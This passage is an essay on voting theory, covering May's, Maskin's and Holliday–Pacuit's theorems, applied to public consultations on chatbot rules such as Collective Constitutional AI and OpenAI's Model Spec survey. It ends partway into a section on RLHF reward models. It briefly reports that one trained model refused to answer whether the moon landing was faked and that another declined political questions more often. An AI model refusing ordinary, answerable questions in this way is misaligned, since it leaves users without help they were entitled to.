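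This defends plurality rule only for groups that already use one-name ballots, and Goodin and List do not defend those ballots. They accept the philosopher Michael Dummett's point that how many voters think an option the worst matters just as much as how many think it the best. In the club, 53 of the 100 members rank A last, and A would lose to either of the other sites in a two-way vote. This doesn't count against plurality rule under the theorem because the ballots don't record it.

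One-name ballots have practical advantages. They are easy to fill in, and they may concentrate support on the leading candidates. Goodin and List cite California's 2003 recall election, in which 135 candidates stood and five got 98 per cent of the vote. They also point out that changing how a few hundred officials count votes is often easier than changing how millions of people cast them. That is a good reason for a country to keep its ballots for now, but a club of 100 people can easily change its ballots.

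Plurality rule also makes members guess how others will vote. If eight of the 23 members who rank C first and B second vote for B instead, B beats A by 38 to 37. If five of B's supporters vote for C instead, C beats A by the same score. But if both groups switch, A wins with 37 votes to B's 33 and C's 30.

### Several names on each ballot

Under *approval voting*, each voter names as many options as she likes, and the option that the most voters name wins. Goodin and List found that May's conditions don't single out this rule, even when ballots let voters name several options. The conditions also allow a rule that divides each voter's support equally among the options she names, so a voter who names two gives each half a vote.

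The difference can change the result. Suppose eight of the 23 members who rank C first and B second name both, and everyone else in the club names only a favourite. Under approval voting, B wins with 38 votes to A's 37 and C's 33. If each of the eight members' two names counts as half a vote, B gets 34 votes and A wins.

To exclude the second rule, Goodin and List strengthen anonymity. Under ordinary anonymity, the tellers can shuffle whole ballots. Under *optionwise anonymity*, each member hands in a separate slip for each site, approving it or not, and the tellers shuffle each site's slips separately. They can't tell who approved one site and who approved two, so they can't give approvals different weights on that basis. When this condition replaces ordinary anonymity, only approval voting remains.

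Both rules arguably treat members equally. Dividing a vote gives every member who names a site the same total vote, while approval voting gives every judgment of a site the same weight. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, who developed approval voting, described the second idea as "one candidate, one vote". May's theorem doesn't help to choose between these ideas, because they don't conflict when each voter can support only one option.

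The main weakness of approval voting is that a voter's ranking doesn't determine how many options she approves. If all 100 members name only their favourite site, A wins with 37 votes. If they all name their top two, C wins with 79 votes to B's 74 and A's 47. If only the 21 members who rank A first and B second name two sites, B wins with 51. So any of the three sites can win without any member changing her ranking. Members who expect a close race between B and C have a reason to name whichever of those two they prefer, even if they have a low opinion of it.

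### Reading strength of preference from a ranking

Ranked ballots give a group more information, but Arrow's condition of independence prevents the group from using some of it. Under this condition, the group's ranking of B and C can't depend on where members put A. Maskin (2024) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that the condition is too strict, because A's position can be evidence of how much members care about the choice between B and C.

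In the club, ten members rank C first, A second and B third, while 23 rank C first, B second and A third. Both groups prefer C to B, but only the ten put A between them. Suppose each member privately rates one site at 10, another at 6 and the third at 0, and any site is equally likely to get any rating. A member who prefers C to B rates C ten points higher than B if she puts A between them, six points higher if she puts A first, and four points higher if she puts A last.

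With other ratings the numbers would differ, but the average difference between two options is always larger when the voter ranks another option between them. Maskin shows that this is the only such inference we can draw from a ranking if we know nothing else about the options. We can't tell, for example, whether a voter who puts A first cares more about the choice between B and C than one who puts A last.

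He therefore proposes *modified independence*. The group's ranking of two options must stay the same if every voter keeps them in the same order, with the same number of options between them. Plurality rule fails even this weaker condition. If the 23 members who rank C, B, A had ranked B, A, C instead, B would have overtaken A by 53 votes to 37, even though these members rank B immediately above A in both cases.

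Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets modified independence, versions of May's conditions, a requirement to rank the options consistently for every profile, and two further conditions. The central step uses a cycle in which a third of the voters rank A, B, C, a third rank B, C, A, and a third rank C, A, B. Anonymity and neutrality require a tie, as with the tenants' cycle. Two of the groups put A one place above B, and the other puts B two places above A, so two one-place preferences must balance one two-place preference.

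By modified independence, A and B also tie in any other profile with the same gaps between them. Positive responsiveness then breaks the tie in favour of whichever option gains support. This matches the Borda count, which gives a two-place gap twice as many points as a one-place gap. Maskin derived this even spacing, rather than assuming it, from treating voters alike and options alike once the group takes account of gaps.

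In the club, 51 members prefer B to C and 49 prefer C to B. Ten of the 49 rank A between C and B, so the Borda count gives their preference double weight. That puts C ahead by 59 to 51, which is why its Borda total is eight points higher than B's.

Maskin's inference is weaker when people know how the options are related. Suppose B's supporters propose a fourth site, D, the plot next to B, and everyone ranks it just below B. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, B now wins with 204 points to C's 161. No member has changed her mind about B and C, and D's place between them shows only that D is much like B. Maskin is thinking of a group that chooses its rule long before it knows the options. That makes the inference more reasonable on average, but it doesn't stop people from proposing options to exploit the rule.

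Voters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their rankings. The 30 members who rank B, C, A could pretend to rank C last. If between nine and 19 of them do this, B wins. If more than 20 do, A wins, the result all 30 like least.

### Whether the Borda count is the only answer

Maskin's proof of the full theorem treats the electorate as a continuous mass of voters, so that support can shift by arbitrarily small amounts. He uses *continuity*, which means roughly that the group can't go from preferring one option to preferring another without passing through a tie. He also uses *ranking consistency*, which means that if separate groups would each arrive at the same ranking, with no ties, the option at the top must also come top when all the groups vote together. These two conditions let him use simpler, symmetrical profiles to build any profile in which two options have equal Borda totals.

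Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, showed that with three options, other rules meet the remaining conditions. To compare C with B, let b₂ and b₁ be the shares of voters who rank C two places and one place above B, and let b₋₂ and b₋₁ be the shares who rank B two places and one place above C. The Borda count ranks C above B if

2b₂ + b₁ − b₋₁ − 2b₋₂ > 0.

One of Gendler's rules, which Maskin describes, splits this sum into two parts and gives them slightly different weights. It ranks C above B if

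(6 + b₂ + b₋₁)(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (6 + b₁ + b₋₂)(b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0.

On the club's original ballots, this rule also picks C. But suppose 60 members had ranked B, C, A, 21 had ranked C, A, B and 19 had ranked C, B, A. The Borda count would pick C by 140 points to 139. The sum in Gendler's formula would be about −0.05, so B would win instead. The example also shows a serious weakness of the Borda count, which lets C win even though 60 of the 100 members rank B first.

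Gendler's rule is too contrived for a club to adopt, but it shows that modified independence and May's conditions are not enough on their own. Ranking consistency excludes Gendler's rule, and Maskin knows of no rule in use that fails ranking consistency. A group choosing among familiar rules can therefore still rely on Maskin's theorem.

Gendler also found such rules for large enough finite electorates. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends Maskin's result to a finite number of voters by replacing continuity with the condition that a small change in voters' preferences must not have too large an effect on the outcome.

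May's theorem is easier to extend when there are more than three options. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that for a finite electorate, only the Borda count accepts every profile, respects unanimous preferences, is anonymous and neutral, and satisfies Maskin's modified independence condition. Replacing respect for unanimous preferences with a weak form of positive responsiveness allows only one other rule, which declares every vote a tie.

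### Spoilers and Minimax

A *spoiler* is a losing option whose presence changes which other option wins. Under plurality rule, C is a spoiler in the club's vote, because without it B would beat A by 53 to 47. Holliday and Pacuit give the 2000 presidential election in Florida as a plausible real example.

They also find spoilers under *instant runoff voting*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices. Their examples are the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and a 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House. In the club, instant runoff voting would eliminate B first and then elect C by 63 to 37, although B would have beaten C if A had not been on the list.

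Holliday and Pacuit call a rule *immune to spoilers* if a winning option still wins after an option it beats head to head is added, unless the new option itself wins. The Borda count fails this test on the club's ballots. Without A, B beats C by 51 to 49. Adding A makes C the Borda winner, even though B beats A head to head.

Maskin nevertheless says that modified independence rules out spoilers. He defines them more narrowly, as options that change the order of two others when some voters move them from last place to first. A matters here because ten members put it between C and B. If they had put it last, B would have won the Borda count by 114 points to 112. Maskin sees those ten rankings as evidence that the members care more about the choice between B and C. Holliday and Pacuit hold that B has lost because of an option that it would have beaten.

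Their second main condition is *positive involvement*. If an option is winning, adding a voter who ranks it first must not make it lose. Many rules violate this condition when there is a cycle, even though it sounds easy to satisfy.

Suppose five of the 23 members who rank C, B, A change their rankings to A, C, B. A then beats B by 52 to 48, B beats C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 58 to 42. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses plurality picks A, because there is no Condorcet winner and A has the most first places, with 42. If three more members join and rank A, C, B, C beats B by 52 to 51 and A by 58 to 45. C is now the Condorcet winner, so A loses because three people who ranked it first joined the vote.

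*Minimax* avoids this result. It picks the option whose worst two-way defeat is smallest, measured by how many more voters preferred the opponent. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so minimax always picks it.

| Site | Worst defeat on the original ballots | Worst defeat after five members change |
|---|---|---|
| A | by 26 votes, to C | by 16 votes, to C |
| B | none | by 4 votes, to A |
| C | by 2 votes, to B | by 2 votes, to B |
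| Minimax winner | B | C |

The Minimax winner is also the option that needs the fewest extra voters to become a Condorcet winner. After the change, C needs three, B needs five and A needs 17.

### Why the conditions lead to Minimax

Holliday and Pacuit prove that, with three options, any rule that meets May's conditions, positive involvement, a weak form of immunity to spoilers and two less controversial conditions must choose among the Minimax winners, though it can break ties between them in various ways. The less controversial conditions are that a winning option still wins if each voter is joined by another with the same ranking, or if six new voters arrive, one with each possible ranking. As with two options, positive responsiveness has to hold only when a voter makes a full switch, here by moving an option from last place to first.

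The first step is to show that a Condorcet winner must win. Suppose A is the sole winner on the club's original ballots, so C loses. B would win without C and beats C head to head, so B must win, which is a contradiction. If C is the sole winner, the same argument applies with A as the losing option. If A or C ties with B, Holliday and Pacuit enlarge the electorate and then change one ballot, which makes that rival the sole winner while B still beats both rivals.

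Positive involvement handles most cycles. Suppose A wins after the five members change their ballots. Add three members who rank A, C, B, as before. By positive involvement, A must still win. But C is now the Condorcet winner, so by the first step C alone must win.

Ruling out B takes longer, because new members who rank B first can only widen B's margin over C. Holliday and Pacuit change this kind of cycle into an easier one by adding, altering and removing ballots. They then reverse those changes one at a time and use their conditions to show that the Minimax winner still wins.

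They also show that the theorem doesn't need anonymity. With two options, their other conditions ensure that the larger side wins, partly because adding a pair of voters with opposite preferences must never make a winning option lose, whoever those voters are. This requirement is already a way of treating voters equally, so the theorem doesn't show that equality is irrelevant.

The Borda count meets all of the argument's conditions except immunity to spoilers, so someone who prefers it can reject only that condition and accept the rest of the argument.

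### How Minimax goes wrong

Under Minimax, a losing option can also affect the choice between the other two. When the five members moved A from last place to first, they still ranked C just above B, but the Minimax winner changed from B to C. Modified independence forbids this. Holliday and Pacuit don't count it as a spoiler effect, because B no longer beats A. The change could also be strategic, since if the five still preferred C, then B, then A, they would have got their favourite site by ranking their least favourite first.

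With four options, Minimax can elect an option that loses to every other one head to head. Suppose 99 voters divide equally among the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, and 49 of them rank a fourth option, D, first while the other 50 rank it last. D loses to each of the others by 50 to 49. But A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 66 to 33, so D has the smallest worst defeat and wins. This is hard to explain to the 50 voters who ranked D last, though a defender could say that D would be the Condorcet winner with just two more supporters.

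This fault is hard to repair. Holliday and Pacuit prove that with four options, any rule that meets their main conditions and depends only on which option wins each head-to-head contest and which margins are larger will sometimes elect such an option. They leave open whether their conditions lead to Minimax with more than three options.

With four or more options, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner sometimes gives a voter a better result if she stays at home. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) cites a 1988 proof of this by the economist Hervé Moulin. Minimax meets positive involvement, so a voter can't make her favourite lose by voting if it would have won without her. But her vote can still change the winner from her second choice, for example, to an option she likes less.

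Weakening Arrow's independence condition can also lead to rules other than the Borda count. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit 2020) weakens it differently and derives a rule called Split Cycle. With three options, Split Cycle also chooses from among the Minimax winners.

### Where two-way majorities are enough

Another approach is to keep majority voting on pairs and ask when it works. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) limit which rankings voters may have. Majority voting then meets their conditions if and only if the permitted rankings can't form a cycle. It meets them for every set of rankings where another rule does, and for some sets where that rule fails.

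Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, add the requirement that no group of voters can gain by misreporting its preferences. They also require anonymity, neutrality, respect for unanimous preferences, a clear winner except in rare ties, and a version of independence in which a winner must keep winning if losing options drop out. If any rule can meet all these conditions on a given set of rankings, majority voting is the only one that does.

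The proof starts with two options, A and B. Suppose a rule picks A although 53 of the 100 members prefer B. By anonymity and neutrality, the rule must pick B when only 47 prefer it, so six of B's supporters can make B win by pretending to prefer A. Now suppose a rule picks A from a longer list although a majority prefers B. Independence requires A to keep winning if every option except A and B drops out, but the two-option argument has ruled that out. Dasgupta and Maskin show that the result still holds when only very small groups can coordinate.

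Cycles are impossible if nobody ranks the middle option last. They are also impossible if every set of three options includes one that people feel so strongly about that nobody ranks it second. A almost meets this second condition, since 90 of the 100 members rank it first or last. But the other ten rank C, A, B, which can form a cycle with two rankings that other members hold, A, B, C and B, C, A. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the club, although its ballots do produce a Condorcet winner. If the ten had ranked C, B, A instead, the theorem would have applied, and B would have been both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner.

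Voters might also create a cycle by reporting rankings that nobody really holds. To deal with this, Dasgupta and Maskin extend majority voting so that it chooses at random from the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside it. If five members falsely rank A, C, B, as before, that set contains all three sites. Under Minimax they would be certain to get C, but under this rule they risk getting A. Dasgupta and Maskin treat this risk as enough to deter them. In practice, someone who wants C badly and sees little difference between A and B might take the risk.

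The restriction matters less in large elections, where cycles are rare. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a study by Russell Mindich that found a Condorcet winner in every one of more than 1,500 contests for the Australian House of Representatives.

### Choosing between the rules

The theorems begin with different ballots and add different conditions, which express different values.

| Theorem | Ballot | What it adds to May's conditions | Rule | Value behind the addition | Site chosen |
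|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodin and List, first theorem | One name | Nothing | Plurality rule | No further value: each voter's one choice counts equally | A |
| Goodin and List, second theorem | Any number of names | Optionwise anonymity | Approval voting | Each judgment of an option counts equally | A, B or C |
| Maskin | Ranking | Modified independence, ranking consistency and continuity | Borda count | Strength of preference matters | C |
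| Holliday and Pacuit | Ranking of three options | Immunity to spoilers and positive involvement, with two minor conditions | Minimax, up to ties | Losing options and extra supporters should not defeat a winner | B |
| Dasgupta and Maskin | Ranking from a set without cycles | Independence and no gain from misreporting | Majority voting on pairs | Voters should be able to vote honestly | B |

A group that can change its ballot format has little reason to use plurality rule for an important choice among three or more options. Plurality works well enough if more than half of the members rank the same option first, or if members know only which option they like best. It works worst when similar options split their support, because an option that most people dislike can then win.

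Approval voting suits a group that needs something most members can accept, such as a date for a meeting, because each member can approve the dates when she can come. The club's sites don't divide so clearly into acceptable and unacceptable, so members would probably decide how many to approve by guessing which sites could win.

The Borda count makes most sense when members rank honestly, someone without a stake in the result has drawn up the list of options, and a broadly liked compromise is better than a narrow majority's favourite. Option C is such a compromise, since 79 members rank it first or second. Organised factions can exploit the count by adding similar options or ranking a strong rival last, so it is risky in a bitter dispute.

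In a bitter dispute, majority voting on pairs has the advantage that nobody can name another listed site that most members prefer to the winner. The club could use it to choose B, and use Minimax only if there is a cycle. But B beats C by only two votes, and the result would be the same even if the 49 members who prefer C cared much more about the difference than those who prefer B.

The club should choose its rule before anyone knows how the members rank the sites. Once the rankings are known, a vote on the rule would be a vote on the sites. If members voted on the rules in pairs, the 53 who prefer B to A would choose majority voting over plurality rule, and the 51 who prefer B to C would choose it over the Borda count. Majority voting would win, but only because the club had already used it to choose between the rules.

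## Consulting the public on how AI should behave

Some AI companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. Like the club, a company that does this must decide who votes, on which options, with what kind of ballot and under which rule. It must also turn the result into instructions for a model, the trained program that writes the chatbot's answers. May's conditions concern only the step from votes to outcome, and the other steps can matter just as much.

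### Rules for a chatbot from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran an early exercise of this kind with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI. They used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles called its *constitution*. Anthropic invited roughly 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

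For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 voters through a survey company. They matched them to the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match by race with the company's tools. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The anonymity condition in May's theorem covers only the people on the list of voters, which did not include Claude's users outside the United States.

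The organisers wrote 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add their own after voting on at least 30, and they contributed 1,127. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution would not have given the model a way to report it.

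Huang and colleagues think the starting statements made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. That is reasonable, but moderation mattered more, because a statement the moderators removed could not win, and neutrality applies only to the options that reach the ballot.

Participants could answer "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" to each statement, but the ballot did not record how much they cared. They cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most 139 for each of the 275 statements, so about one participant in seven decided the result for a typical statement.

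### Multiplying support across groups

Participants voted on Polis, an online platform that places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and then divides them into clusters. It found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. Those add up to 1,094, not 1,002, and the reported average of 34 votes each also fits the larger number better, so it is uncertain exactly how many people's votes counted.

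The organisers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which is the share of each group that agrees, multiplied across the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which explains the measure under a slightly different name, estimates each share as

p = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2).

The score for a statement with k groups is then p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. The extra 1 and 2 matter most when few people have voted. With no votes, they set a group's share to one half and avoid division by zero.

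Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 80 and 20, and everyone votes on three statements. The scores here leave out the extra 1 and 2.

| The chatbot should | Support among the 80 | Support among the 20 | Total supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| be brief | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 74 | 0.09 |
| cite sources | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 60 | 0.36 |
| be formal | 8 (10%) | 18 (90%) | 26 | 0.09 |

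The full formula would leave all three scores roughly unchanged, at 0.12, 0.35 and 0.09. Citing sources scores four times as high as being brief, although it has 14 fewer supporters. Being brief and being formal score the same in the table, although one has nearly three times as many supporters as the other.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the 2023 process as "a kind of rule by the majority". Every statement that was included had majority support, but majority support was not enough for inclusion. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. The median statement scored 0.70 and was left out, although with two groups that score means at least 70 per cent of each group agreed.

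A statement could also fail with more total support than one that passed. If the voters on each statement divided between the groups in the same proportions as the participants, a statement could pass with 82 per cent support, provided that everyone in the smaller group agreed, while another could fail with 90 per cent if everyone in the larger group agreed but only 72 per cent of the smaller group did.

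### Which of May's conditions the score meets

We can treat each statement as a choice between two options, putting it in the constitution or leaving it out. Once the software has formed the groups, the score and the cut-off give exactly one result, so the rule is decisive.

The rule is also anonymous, even though it multiplies by group. The software draws the groups from the votes, so if two people exchange all their votes, they also exchange groups and every score stays the same. The rule would not be anonymous if the groups depended on something else, such as age or country.

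But the rule fails optionwise anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same when people exchange their votes on one statement and keep their other votes. Suppose a supporter of brief answers in the group of 80 swaps that one vote with an opponent in the group of 20, and the groups stay the same. There are still 74 supporters, but the score rises from 0.09 to 0.13. An extra supporter in the group of 20 would raise the original score 36 times as much as an extra supporter in the group of 80.

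The rule is not neutral between including a statement and leaving it out. Like the club's 60-vote rule, its cut-off favours one option, in this case having no rule on the subject. If 60 per cent of each group agrees, the score is 0.36 and the statement fails. If everyone switches sides, the score is 0.16 and it still fails. The formula is, however, neutral between one statement and another.

Positive responsiveness is less certain. With the groups fixed, another "Agree" always raises the score, but a change from "Disagree" to "Pass" does not, because the formula divides by all votes, including passes. The groups may also change when votes do. Suppose 90 of 100 people support a statement. If the other ten are split evenly between two groups of 50, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is above the cut-off. If all ten are in a group of 20, the score is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5, which is well below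 it. So a vote in a statement's favor could still lower its score by causing the software to redraw the groups.

The score also depends on the number of groups. Support of 90 per cent in every group gives a score of 0.81 with two groups but only 0.59 with five. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary greatly with how the software chooses the groups.

### Whether the score protects minorities

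The Computational Democracy Project presents the measure as a guard against the "tyranny of the majority", because one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, which documents a similar tool, tells users "This is not a majority vote!" and says that groups have equal weight whatever their size.

When groups differ in size, giving them equal weight gives each member of the smaller group more weight than each member of the larger one. With a cut-off of 0.723, six of the 20 can block a statement that the other 94 people support, while it would take 23 of the 80 to do the same. A defender can reply that the larger group needs less protection, and that a rule for a chatbot that everyone uses should be one that every part of the public can accept. This reply is strongest where leaving a rule out does little harm. For example,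 if people disagree about whether answers should be brief, each user can ask for the length she wants.

However, this protection only lets a minority block rules. The 20 can stop the 80 from imposing brevity, but they can't get formality adopted. A minority that needs a particular rule, such as one that makes answers usable with a screen reader, still has to persuade most of the other group. If it fails, the model's behavior on that point depends on the company and on whatever else the model has learned.

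The minorities that the formula protects are also opinion groups, which need not be the people most at risk. If disabled participants are spread over both groups, the formula gives their votes no special protection. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy. But an organised faction could try to gain a veto by voting alike on everything, so that the software puts its members in their own group.

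Group-aware consensus departs from political equality whenever the groups differ in size. Someone who thinks a permanent minority is entitled to more than an equal vote may accept that. But then it is better to defend the veto openly, and to say which minorities should have one, than to leave that choice to a clustering program.

### What changed in the model

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), this produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's existing set. The two sets shared about half their ideas. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

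Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large difference for disability. Human ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a small difference in how harmful the answers were. Huang and colleagues label the second scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model did better on it.

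When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public model seems to have declined to answer more often. Its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. A public that asks for impartiality may therefore get a model that is less representative of its own opinions.

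Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The exercise shows that a public vote can change a model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model did what the voters wanted.

A vote appears to have had much less influence on Anthropic's later constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers.

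### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. This electorate was wider than Anthropic's but still small compared with the number of people who use such chatbots.

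Each participant saw between five and 20 sample requests and ranked four possible answers to each, giving reasons, rather than voting on the Spec itself. The researchers had chosen requests for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. That figure is not the share of people who approve of the Spec. It depends on the sample requests and on how the model interpreted the rules, which OpenAI admits another model might interpret differently.

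Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. The first used a model to look for patterns in the disagreements, suggest new wording and test whether that wording brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked the drafts against the participants' stated reasons. The researcher picked up points that the automated method missed, such as what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicide. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

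No function mapped participants' rankings to rules, so May's conditions can't apply to the exercise as a whole. The same rankings could have led to different changes with other reviewers, so the process was not decisive in May's sense. It was not neutral either, because OpenAI was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec, whatever the participants preferred.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, says that OpenAI clarified its rules to allow political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants supported allowing political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI did not adopt this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

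OpenAI had a good reason to treat the rankings as advice, because a participant who sees one persuasive message for one user can't judge what would happen if a model wrote millions of them. But this meant that the participants had no share in the decision itself. Those who wanted tailored political content were overruled by reviewers they had not chosen, even though they may have been in the majority. People who lose an ordinary vote can at least learn that more people voted the other way. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

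### What consultations published in 2026 add

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same OpenAI survey. After ranking the answers, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could write and rate their own. These ratings record strength of preference, so people can exaggerate, as in the example of the club's reading room.

To score a model's answer, the researchers weighted each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. People could also write in their own criteria, which no one else rated. If someone gave her own criterion a 10, it had a weight of 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people had rated at 5 on average. Someone who wrote a criterion could therefore have far more influence than someone who only rated those provided.

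The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. They warn that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. This is roughly the opposite of the fault in group-aware consensus, which lets a small group block a popular statement.

A follow-up study asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, to rank new answers. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also combined everyone's rankings by averaging each answer's position, which gives the same order as the Borda count. The scores matched about 75 per cent of the two-way comparisons in that combined order. A model could therefore suit the crowd better than it suits a typical member. The researchers published a dataset for measuring models,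 which did not itself change any model's rules.

Larger surveys don't necessarily give a model clearer instructions. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64 per cent feared AI would cause job losses and 48 per cent ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes. These answers may help a company or government set priorities, but they don't specify how a chatbot should answer a question.

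Other consultations give people time for discussion. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to run, brought together 503 people from India and the United States in November 2025 to discuss how people should use AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft also took part. Changes in technology can bring back options that an earlier consultation excluded. In 2023, Anthropic's moderators assumed that a chatbot could not report illegal activity, but an agent with access to email could.

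Public input can also serve as evidence instead of as votes. *Who is the public?* (Dai 2026) proposes building tests of AI systems from people's reports of their own experience. If ten users show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company should fix it even if a thousand others have had no trouble. May's conditions are not appropriate here, because the question is whether the reports are true, and the number of people who make them matters only as evidence of that.

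### When separate majorities contradict each other

Most of these exercises ask for separate judgments on many statements or criteria. The combined results can be inconsistent even if each person's judgments are consistent and every vote meets all four of May's conditions. Suppose three equal-sized groups vote on how an assistant should answer questions about a risky medical treatment.

| | The choice is the user's own | If it is the user's own, the assistant should inform her fully | The assistant should inform her fully |
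|---|---|---|---|
| First group | yes | yes | yes |
| Second group | no | yes | no |
| Third group | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two-thirds accept that the choice is the user's own, and two-thirds accept that if it is, the assistant should inform her fully. Together these imply that it should, but two-thirds reject that conclusion. The contradiction comes from the logical link between the votes, not from a majority cycle, which can't arise when each vote has only two options.

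If the company has the public vote only on the first two statements and draws the conclusion itself, the assistant will inform the user fully. If the public votes only on the conclusion, the assistant won't. So whoever decides which statements go on the ballot can decide how the assistant behaves, without changing any votes.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat people alike, apply the same standard to every statement, and always return a complete and consistent set of judgments on linked statements like these. Changing the voting rule therefore won't remove the problem unless the new rule gives up at least one of these conditions.

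Group-aware consensus can avoid the contradiction by giving up completeness. If the software finds these same three groups, each statement has no support in at least one of them, so all three statements score close to zero and are left out of the constitution. The constitution is then consistent, but the assistant has no instruction on a question about which every group had a clear view.

A high cut-off also helps prevent contradictions among the accepted statements. If more than two-thirds of the voters accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject any one of them, so at least one person must accept all three. Since that person is consistent, the statements can't contradict each other. The 2023 cut-off was high enough to guarantee this for three statements, but longer chains need more support. For ten linked statements, more than nine-tenths of the voters must accept each one.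 The guarantee also depends on everyone voting on all the statements, and on Polis most participants voted on only a small share of them.

*Belief aggregation on argument maps in diverse and polarised groups* reports simulations of groups of 51 people whose opinions were linked by arguments. Contradictory majorities were much more likely in diverse groups than in groups whose members thought alike. Although the voters were simulated, the finding suggests a difficulty for public consultations, which usually try to include as many different views as possible.

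If contradictory principles do get through, someone or something has to choose between them. Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between principles to the model. Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to remove conflicts when they made their shorter list. For one request in their data, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant's criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another was to include relevant Islamic context. The choice between them comes after the vote, and participants have no direct say in it.

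Voters could instead choose between whole constitutions, whose authors can remove contradictions before anyone votes. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions after three months of training. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. AI companies and research organisations could submit constitutions, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The council would not draft its own, so its members would have an equal say only over what others had submitted.

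The council would also need a rule for more than two options, which brings difficulties. If each member votes for three constitutions and the three with the most votes win, any 51 members who vote together can choose all three. If each member votes for only one, any 26 who vote together can guarantee their favourite a place among the three.

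## Counting pairwise comparisons when training AI

Companies train chatbots on written principles and also on the choices of paid raters, who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Each comparison is like the tenants' vote between a roof and a boiler, and for a single pair of answers a company could count the choices. But it also needs to judge answers that no rater has seen, so it converts the choices into scores. The highest score doesn't always go to the answer that a majority prefers.

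### From choices to scores

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a program called a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a rater picks a is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

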